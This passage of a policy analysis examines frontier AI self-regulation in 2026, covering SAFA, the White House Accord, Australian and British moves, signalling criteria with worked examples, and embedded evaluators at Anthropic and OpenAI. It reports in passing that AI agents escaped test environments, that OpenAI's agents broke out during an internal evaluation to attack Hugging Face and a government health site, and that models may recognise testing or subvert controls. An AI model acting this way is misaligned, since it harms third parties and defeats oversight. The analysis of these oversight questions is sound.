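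Some members have since asked for national rules. On 2 June 2026, the day after a White House executive order on AI security, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman met leaders in Congress the same week. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were then circulating a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says the company wants a durable federal framework to come with a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests models. In September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, called for formal standards and a regulatory body, according to ETV Bharat.

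Support for a specific law is stronger evidence than support for regulation in general, because a lab can back a national framework while expecting Congress to do nothing. A national law could also replace stricter state laws, an outcome OpenAI had sought in 2025. Tam reports that by late November 2026, members of both parties had proposed mandatory audits, incident reports, tests before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems. None of the proposals had become law.

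### Australia and Britain after the incidents

Australia moved quickly from voluntary arrangements towards compulsory ones. On 10 November 2026, less than two months after revealing that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website, the government announced that it would legislate mandatory protections. Every frontier AI company operating in the country would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, publish a safety framework, allow independent evaluations and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator would enforce these duties with what the government called significant penalties, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

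On the same day, the government published and accepted the 18 recommendations of its review of the breach. It called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. After this one serious incident, Australia did not leave the matter to the industry, even though OpenAI was a member of the Forum and had made voluntary commitments.

A voluntary offer may even have shaped the Australian plans. Anthropic promised in September to admit outside evaluators, and an Australian parliamentary committee later recommended evaluators with "employee-like access" in its final report, summarised in Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee also wanted to stop regulators from penalising a company on the basis of information it was forced to report. That would address the Frontier Model Forum's warning that companies share less when a disclosure can be used against them.

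Australia has not yet passed a law. The announcement came without a draft bill, a starting date or a definition precise enough to determine which models are covered. Companies usually lobby over these details, so the fourth premise has not yet been tested there.

British ministers are pursuing an international agreement. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a committee that he wanted G20 leaders to ratify one in Manchester in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. In the same week, on 4 December 2026, King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace, with executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI present. The principles state that developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but they are not designed to shape a future regulatory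 system, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Attending the launch gave the companies good publicity without binding them to anything, but there is no sign that it led Burnham to lower his aims.

Canada and five other countries signed another declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security, with ten AI companies, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI. The companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

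### Hassabis's proposal for a federally supervised body

The United States has the most at stake because most frontier labs are there, and a private body has come closest to taking a regulator's place there. The idea began in a different form on 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokerages' self-regulator (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026). He then discussed it with the heads of other labs and with government, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026).

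In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wanted the federal government to oversee the body and the industry to provide most of the money. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that passed certain thresholds on them would count as a frontier model. Less capable models, such as most from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

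At first, labs would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before a company could deploy it in the American market. The labs would help write the early tests, but the body would later develop secret ones so nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough.

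This plan would move from voluntary rules to compulsory ones, and Hassabis wrote that the second stage "could quickly follow". He set no date for it and did not say who would decide when the tests were ready. If the labs could put off that decision, the voluntary stage might last for years. Federal oversight was the main protection against such a delay.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of the same story in The Information, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved.

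If that account is right, it is the best available evidence for the fourth premise, because officials put off their own role and asked the labs to go first. But it also complicates the charge, because the three labs planning the private body had wanted federal oversight, and the companies that resisted it opposed new rules of any kind. Opposition to regulation displaced the government body, and the private body came afterwards. The account rests on unnamed sources, and officials may have had other reasons they did not share with the companies.

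### What the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would do

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later The Information described the plan for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The three labs want it to support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and accredit independent auditors. It would also spell out how labs should carry out their existing safety commitments.

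A common definition of testing could be valuable, because the companies' promises to governments are vague about testing and a definition would make failures to keep them easier to see. But the definition might match the least demanding practice among the three founders.

| | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's role | Oversees the body; federal agencies help with security tests | None |
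| Who takes part | Volunteers at first, later every lab that deploys a frontier model in the US | Undecided |
| Who tests the models | The body, with federal agencies and outside auditors | Outside testers; the founders have not decided whether SAFA would test too |
| Result of failing | No deployment in the US, once the tests are compulsory | Not set out |
| Slowing development | The body could coordinate a slowdown | Not among the reported tasks |

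The largest gap is in SAFA's enforcement powers. Brokerages are legally required to belong to FINRA, but no law would require a lab to belong to SAFA, so a lab that disliked a finding could resign and keep selling its models. The founders could sign contracts that make leaving expensive, or large customers could refuse to buy from a lab without SAFA's approval. Tam already advises businesses to check their contracts with AI developers for safety and reporting obligations, so pressure from customers is plausible, though no published plan relies on it.

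It is also undecided which models would need assessment. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine this. The founders do not expect Meta and many open-source developers to be in the first round, although their models could come under the standards later if they reached the threshold. Leaving Meta out makes agreement easier, but the founders would then compete with a large lab that had accepted none of the same obligations.

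According to 李, the people the working group has discussed for the top posts include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano. Christiano knows the subject well, but he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so appointing him would raise a question about his independence. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

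SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. One news aggregator reported a formal launch in October, but no better source appears to have confirmed it. The founders were aiming for the end of the year or early 2027, so they have not missed their target.

### Objections to SAFA, and the case for starting now

Stan reports that Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and that Nick Clegg, at a conference in Amsterdam, criticised the idea that labs could police themselves. As a Meta executive, Clegg had welcomed the company's entry into the Frontier Model Forum in 2024. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped to create modern AI, argued during the fight over SB 1047 that companies should not grade their own homework. BetaKit notes that he and Geoffrey Hinton have continued to call for independent tests and common standards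 of the kind in the Paris call.

The objection that labs would be marking their own homework applies to some of SAFA's tasks more than others. If SAFA accredited auditors who published their findings, the labs would not be assessing themselves, but they would be choosing and paying for the body that decides who may assess them. This arrangement is common in other industries and sometimes works. It is weakest when an auditor can lose accreditation for giving a founding lab a failing grade, and nobody has explained how SAFA would prevent that.

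Some people in the industry have the opposite worry, that SAFA would keep newcomers out. Three of the richest labs would set the thresholds and the tests, and smaller or open-source developers might struggle to influence either. The worry is reasonable, but it assumes that the standards would have enough force to exclude competitors.

李 reports a more telling criticism from a person who had taken part in the Frontier Model Forum's work. This person doubted that such bodies solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new institution. The Forum already has a mandate to support standards, and its largest members would not need a second body for that purpose if they thought the Forum was enough. SAFA's founders could reply that it is meant to take part in testing and assessment, which the Forum leaves to its members.

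The defence of SAFA starts with the lack of an alternative. Congress has not acted, and people in the industry doubt that CAISI has the expertise and money to examine the newest models properly, according to ETV Bharat. Agents escaped from their test environments several times in 2026, so waiting for a good law is also risky. A private standard could be in use within months, and a legislature could later adopt it, as California did with safety frameworks. On this view, even a mediocre rule for reporting incidents would be better than none.

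Whether that is right depends on what Congress would have done without SAFA. A weak standard in 2027 is a gain if Congress would otherwise have done nothing before 2029, but SAFA would be a loss if it gave wavering legislators a reason to drop a mandatory audit, and the public would not easily find out. The founders could reduce this risk by continuing to support a binding law publicly and by asking Congress to take over SAFA's standards on a fixed date. Hassabis's original plan included something like this handover to Congress, but without a date.

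### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, five days after the report about SAFA, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six include the three companies that are planning SAFA. Each company agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for the subject, as Forbes reported in *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026). No court can enforce the Accord, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

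The Accord's main advantage over SAFA is that Meta and xAI signed it. Unlike the White House commitments of 2023, it also asks for an auditor and a board committee. The committee can have real influence because directors have legal duties to the company and may later have to explain why they ignored a warning. But each company would apparently choose its own auditor, and the Accord does not appear to set a common standard for audits. SAFA's planned accreditation of auditors could fill that gap, although neither the White House nor the labs have announced a link between SAFA and the Accord.

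Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the Accord, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead what he called a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). That appears to be the promised appointment, but Clayton has no power under the Accord to punish a company that ignores it. Nearly two months later, Tam still classed the Accord with the voluntary measures that the administration has largely preferred.

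Trump had rejected binding rules before the companies signed anything, so it is hard to blame the Accord for the lack of a federal law. The fourth premise would be true of a president who wanted such rules but accepted the labs' promises as a substitute. The Accord is more likely to matter in Congress, where some members of both parties want a law and opponents of a law can now point to the Accord's six signatures.

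## Criteria that separate substantive coordination from public relations

Any lab can say that it takes safety seriously, so outsiders learn most from acts that a careless lab would avoid. The economist Michael Spence explained this logic using hiring in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't directly see how able an applicant is. But if able people find studying easier, a degree is evidence of ability even when the course taught nothing useful, because less able people wouldn't have found the higher salary worth the effort. If a degree were equally hard for everyone, employers couldn't use it to tell applicants apart.

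### A worked example of a costly signal

The numbers in this example are invented. Looking responsible is worth 100 to any lab, careful or careless. Joining a forum costs every lab 2. A binding safety test before release costs a careful lab 20, mainly in staff time, and a careless lab 150, because its models often fail and it has to hold them back.

| | Careful lab | Careless lab |
|---|---|---|
| Net gain from joining the forum | 100 − 2 = 98 | 100 − 2 = 98 |
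| Net gain from accepting the binding test | 100 − 20 = 80 | 100 − 150 = −50 |

Every lab joins the forum, so membership doesn't show which labs are careful. Accepting the test does, because only a careful lab accepts it.

This works only while the reward lies between the two costs. After a scandal, looking responsible might be worth 200. The careless lab would then gain 50 by accepting the test, so acceptance would no longer identify the careful labs. The public would still benefit from having the careless lab's models tested. The test also has to be binding. Otherwise, a careless lab would accept it for the publicity and withdraw when a model failed.

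Real labs are less predictable, so it is better to think in probabilities. Suppose an observer starts by thinking that a lab is equally likely to be careful or careless. If careful labs take some step with probability *c* and careless labs take it with probability *k*, then the chance that a lab which has taken the step is careful is

*c* / (*c* + *k*).

If careful labs always join the forum and careless ones join 95 per cent of the time, a lab's joining raises an observer's estimate that it is careful from 50 per cent to only 1 / 1.95, or about 51 per cent. If careful labs accept the binding test 80 per cent of the time and careless ones 20 per cent, accepting it raises the estimate from 50 per cent to 0.8 / 1.0, or 80 per cent, and refusing it lowers the estimate to 20 per cent.

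Signals like these identify labs that were already careful, but they don't show that a forum made any lab more careful. A forum made up entirely of careful labs could still change nothing. The criteria therefore have to cover changes in conduct as well as signs of good intentions.

### Eight criteria

Most of the criteria come from the record of older industries and from the advice that Wang and colleagues gave governments after scoring the White House commitments. Some come from a commenter in an online discussion of AI safety, who asked how many full-time employees the Frontier Model Forum has, whom they answer to, what its budget is, who sits on its board and what its workshops have achieved. The commenter wasn't accusing the Forum of anything and hoped it was doing good work, but pointed out that industry bodies range from mere publicity to real power, and that a body's existence on paper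 doesn't show where it falls.

#### Precise promises

A precise promise states a goal and the evidence that would show the company had reached it. Wang and colleagues recommended including both and fitting promises to the company, since a pledge to protect model weights means little from a firm that mostly doesn't build models. A promise is precise enough if two strangers with the same evidence would agree on whether the company had kept it.

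A company can fake precision by giving a detailed promise a narrow scope. The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, they committed a lab that stayed slightly behind the leaders to nothing about its own models. When more companies signed that September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each signatory's own best model.

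#### Outside verification

The main questions about verification are who does the checking, what they may see and who decides what they publish. A checker passes if it can reach its own conclusion, publish it without the company's approval, and tell readers what the company made it leave out. Evaluators have begun to write such conditions down. The AI Evaluator Forum, which is not connected with the Frontier Model Forum, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations in a standard called AEF-1. According to Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish a policy on how they disclose the vulnerabilities they find.

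The easiest way to fake verification is to invite a respected evaluator and show it very little. Labs used to let outsiders test only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that isn't enough. Some of the worst dangers arise while a company is using a model internally, long before its release. Many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research does this kind of work, so it gains from the argument, but the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports it, since the agents broke out during an internal evaluation.

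#### Consequences for breach

A penalty passes if it outweighs what a member gains by breaking the rule, and if members believe the body would impose it. In the release game, a fine had to exceed 2 points to make a lab wait. The chemical association never used its power to expel members, and some of FINRA's fines were apparently cheaper than compliance.

If a forum has never used a penalty, the threat may have deterred violations, or the forum may have let them go unpunished. An observer can tell which only if someone checks compliance, so penalties are worth little without verification. Contracts could substitute for a forum's penalties, because a lab that broke a signed agreement with a rival could be taken to court.

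#### An independent board and independent money

Most of the commenter's questions concern independence. Judging it requires knowing who appoints and dismisses the director, who pays the staff, and whether a member could cut off money after an unwelcome finding. A body passes if most of its directors owe nothing to the members and its income is secure for several years. The companies appoint every director of the Frontier Model Forum and fund its work, though their three-year funding commitment gives its staff some security. The commenter also asked how many people the Forum now employs and how many people at the labs do Forum work as part of their jobs, but there are still no public answers.

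Members can fake independence by appointing eminent outsiders to a board that only gives advice. The advisory board that the Forum's founders promised in 2023 would have had this weakness.

#### A decision changed at a cost

This criterion comes closest to the definition of substantive coordination and is the hardest to observe. Evidence would be a delayed release, a withdrawn feature or a refused customer, and a reason to think the company would have decided otherwise without the joint body. Wang and colleagues proposed that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, partly so that readers could see whether the companies had changed anything because of it.

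A company can fake a forum's influence by crediting it with a delay that had other causes, such as a late data centre. The best protection is a plan that the company wrote down earlier and can't easily revise. If a lab told its auditors in March that it would release a model in June, then released it in September after a forum's warning, outsiders could compare the planned and actual dates. They had no such record for Anthropic's pretraining delay.

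#### Persistence when a rival moves ahead

A promise of restraint is easy for a leading lab to keep, but hard once a competitor releases a better model. The weeks after such a release are therefore a useful time to check whether the lab is keeping its promise. The lead changes every few weeks, so there are many chances to check. A lab passes if, through several changes of leader, it keeps a promise that puts it at a competitive disadvantage.

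Escape clauses let a lab fail this test without breaking a rule. The competitor clauses in three members' safety frameworks would let a lab relax a safeguard because a rival had none, and still truthfully say that it was following its framework. An observer therefore has to compare the safeguards before and after, as well as check whether the lab complied.

#### Coverage of the main competitors

Which labs a forum needs to include depends on what its members have agreed to do. If they agree to delay their next models, the forum has enough coverage when no outsider could take the lead during the delay. A lab three months behind couldn't overtake them during a six-week delay, but it could during a six-month one. Warnings about jailbreaks are worth exchanging between any two labs that share the same flaw.

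Organisers can make coverage look better than it is by counting signatures. Sixteen companies made the White House commitments, but several did not build frontier models. A larger membership can also lower standards to whatever the least willing member accepts, so wide coverage is good only if the promises remain demanding.

#### Stance towards binding law

A body passes this test if it, or most of its members, supports a specific bill that would bind the members and let outsiders check compliance. A lab can fake this support by backing a national law mainly to get rid of stricter state laws.

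According to Wang and colleagues, the companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 said they intended to follow them until regulation covering the same issues came into force. But three of the signatories, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opposed California's SB 1047 the following year.

A forum can support a law without letting officials design the tests. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the approach behind California's SB 53. Companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims. A forum confident in its members' work would have little to fear from such a law.

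### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-level access, and both have begun letting them in. The labs' progress on this is the best current evidence of whether labs will accept outside verification.

The hardest question in the negotiations was who would control publication. Ten days after the pledges, OpenAI issued seven principles for outside assessors. One was that companies should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use, but less so for a finding that a company has ignored its own rules. By mid-October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both labs had sought significant control over what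 reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

#### Anthropic's terms

On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from the testing organisation METR had started work. Reuters reported that the six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covered.

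Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier, and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. It also mentions early talks with Hugging Face, the victim of OpenAI's agents in July.

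#### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

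| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Anthropic pledged permanent access | Four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Conversations with staff | Not known | With staff OpenAI has approved; assessors must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone else |
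| Findings | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | Redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

Critics thought OpenAI had promised more than this. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied in the same article that the field has no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the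 assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms of the assessments support much of the magazine's criticism.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, praised the choice of assessors and the questions they would study, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI had linked the programme to the White House Accord without mentioning that pledge. The Accord asks for less, so OpenAI may have met its terms while falling short of Altman's pledge.

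Even so, the access is much better than it was. When two METR researchers and a colleague from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face attack that summer, they had six days on OpenAI's premises. Mother Jones reported that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

The timing makes OpenAI's programme a weaker signal. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company at about the same time, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". When looking responsible becomes very valuable, even a lab that dislikes inspection has reason to accept some. The assessments may still find faults, whatever OpenAI's motives.

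#### The first findings

METR published its first results from inside Anthropic on 5 November, from work that had begun before the September pledge. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported the main finding, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This was awkward for a company that was calling for a slowdown and preparing to sell shares. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that can publish such a disagreement has some independence.

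Readers can't check METR's reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details would have shown other developers how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about. His argument is plausible, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead.

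Nobody has shown that the assessment changed a decision at Anthropic. On 26 October, while METR's assessment was close to publication, the company disclosed its six-week delay in pretraining, and the two may have been connected. A statement from either organisation on whether they were connected would be valuable evidence.

#### Who evaluates the evaluators

The labs still choose their own evaluators, a concern experts raised with Reuters, and they choose from a small group. METR works at both companies, and its founder, Beth Barnes, is a possible adviser to the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). ChinaTalk described METR's position as a "monopoly on trust". If one respected organisation checks everyone, its mistakes affect the whole industry, and it has a lot to lose if a lab withdraws access.

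Financial ties can also compromise an evaluator's independence. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which makes it less dependent on any one project, provided the money doesn't come from the labs. Apollo Research has a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which OpenAI helped to finance. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought its role looked much like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Readers need to know about such ties to judge what the evaluators publish, though the ties don't prove that an evaluator will be lenient.

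### How the arrangements compare

The table applies the criteria to five AI arrangements and, as a benchmark, to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

| | Frontier Model Forum | White House commitments, 2023 | White House Accord, 2026 | SAFA, as planned | Evaluators in labs | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise promises | Partly: clear on fees, general on safety | No | Partly: auditor and board committee | Planned | Partly: written terms that differ by evaluator | Yes: a grade for each plant |
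| Outside verification | None published | None | Auditor, apparently chosen by the company | Planned, through accredited auditors | Yes, with limits on access and redactions | Yes: its own inspectors and staff from other plants |
| Consequences for breach | None published | None | None in court | Not known | Bad publicity | Dearer insurance; referral to the regulator |
| Independent board and money | No | No body to run them | Not known | Not known | Partly: separate organisations that the labs choose | No: utilities fund it and dominate its board |
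| Decision changed at a cost | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not yet launched | Not known | Yes: a plant shut down after a referral |
| Persistence when a rival moves ahead | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not yet launched | Not known | Hardly tested: utilities compete little |
| Coverage of main competitors | Six labs; not xAI, Mistral or Chinese labs | Most large US labs; not xAI | Includes Meta and xAI; not Chinese labs | Three founders; Meta not expected at first | Anthropic and OpenAI | Every US nuclear utility |
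| Stance towards binding law | Wants narrow reporting duties | Signatories meant to follow them until regulation came | Signed under a president who rejects binding rules | Founders first wanted federal oversight | Not known | Works alongside a regulator |

INPO fails the independence criterion but is still the most convincing example of a joint body that changed its members' conduct, so it would be a mistake to judge a body by how many criteria it passes. Insurers and the regulator, who don't answer to the utilities, act on what INPO's inspectors find. An AI body run by its members might therefore work if customers, insurers or a government acted on its findings. If no outside party did, the body's own independence would matter much more.

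Evaluators in labs have made the most progress on verification, but neither company has promised to delay a model if the evaluators object. The Forum's column has the most gaps that its own staff could fill without a new law or an antitrust exemption. They could start by reporting the number of employees and one or two examples of a member that changed its plans.

SAFA is the easiest to influence because its founders are still designing it. Before it opens, they could write penalties into its rules and give most board seats to people from outside the labs. If they do neither, critics will have evidence for the charge of window-dressing without waiting several years.

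### Objections to the criteria

Cooperation that requires little sacrifice can be very useful, as the channel game showed, and criteria based on sacrifice would miss it. A warning system therefore shouldn't fail for having no fines. Penalties, persistence and coverage become essential when members say they are restraining one another.

Defenders can also reply that confidentiality hides real work, so the entries marked "not known" may conceal successes. Silence is indeed weak evidence, enough to justify some doubt but not a verdict. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that bodies doing real work publish figures half the time and hollow ones do so one time in ten. An observer who gave a body a 50 per cent chance of doing real work, and then saw no figures, should lower that estimate to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 36 per cent. There are also good reasons for secrecy, since evaluators can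 be attacked. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key giving access to public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

But a body can keep a secret and still tell outsiders how much it is withholding. METR did this when it described the evidence that Anthropic had redacted. The Forum could ask an independent auditor to read its members' warnings and publish only whether members had acted on them.

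Being new is a good defence for a forum on some criteria and a poor one on others. A forum can't show in its first month that members kept their promises after a rival moved ahead, but it can have precise promises, written penalties and outside directors from the start. The assessors at OpenAI deserve patience, since Apollo Research's four months run to about mid-March 2027. SAFA will deserve it too if it opens with proper rules. The Forum is more than three years old and has had time to show that it changed a decision, although it has shared information under a formal agreement for only about half that time.

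The last objection is that a costly act may be wasteful. Spence recognised this problem. In his model, people may spend years on study that adds nothing to their work, only to show that they could do it. Labs could waste money on audits in the same way. High costs can also separate rich companies from poor ones instead of careful companies from careless ones. A $5 million audit is trivial for Google but might be unaffordable for a careful start-up, which would then look irresponsible.

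Signals that a lab is careful should be useful in themselves, and their cost should scale with the lab's size. A test that finds dangerous behaviour before release protects the public even if everyone already knew which labs were careful. Large labs could also pay into a common fund for testing smaller labs' models. The AI Safety Fund has already paid for a test that Anthropic used on one of its models, which is a modest precedent for sharing the cost.
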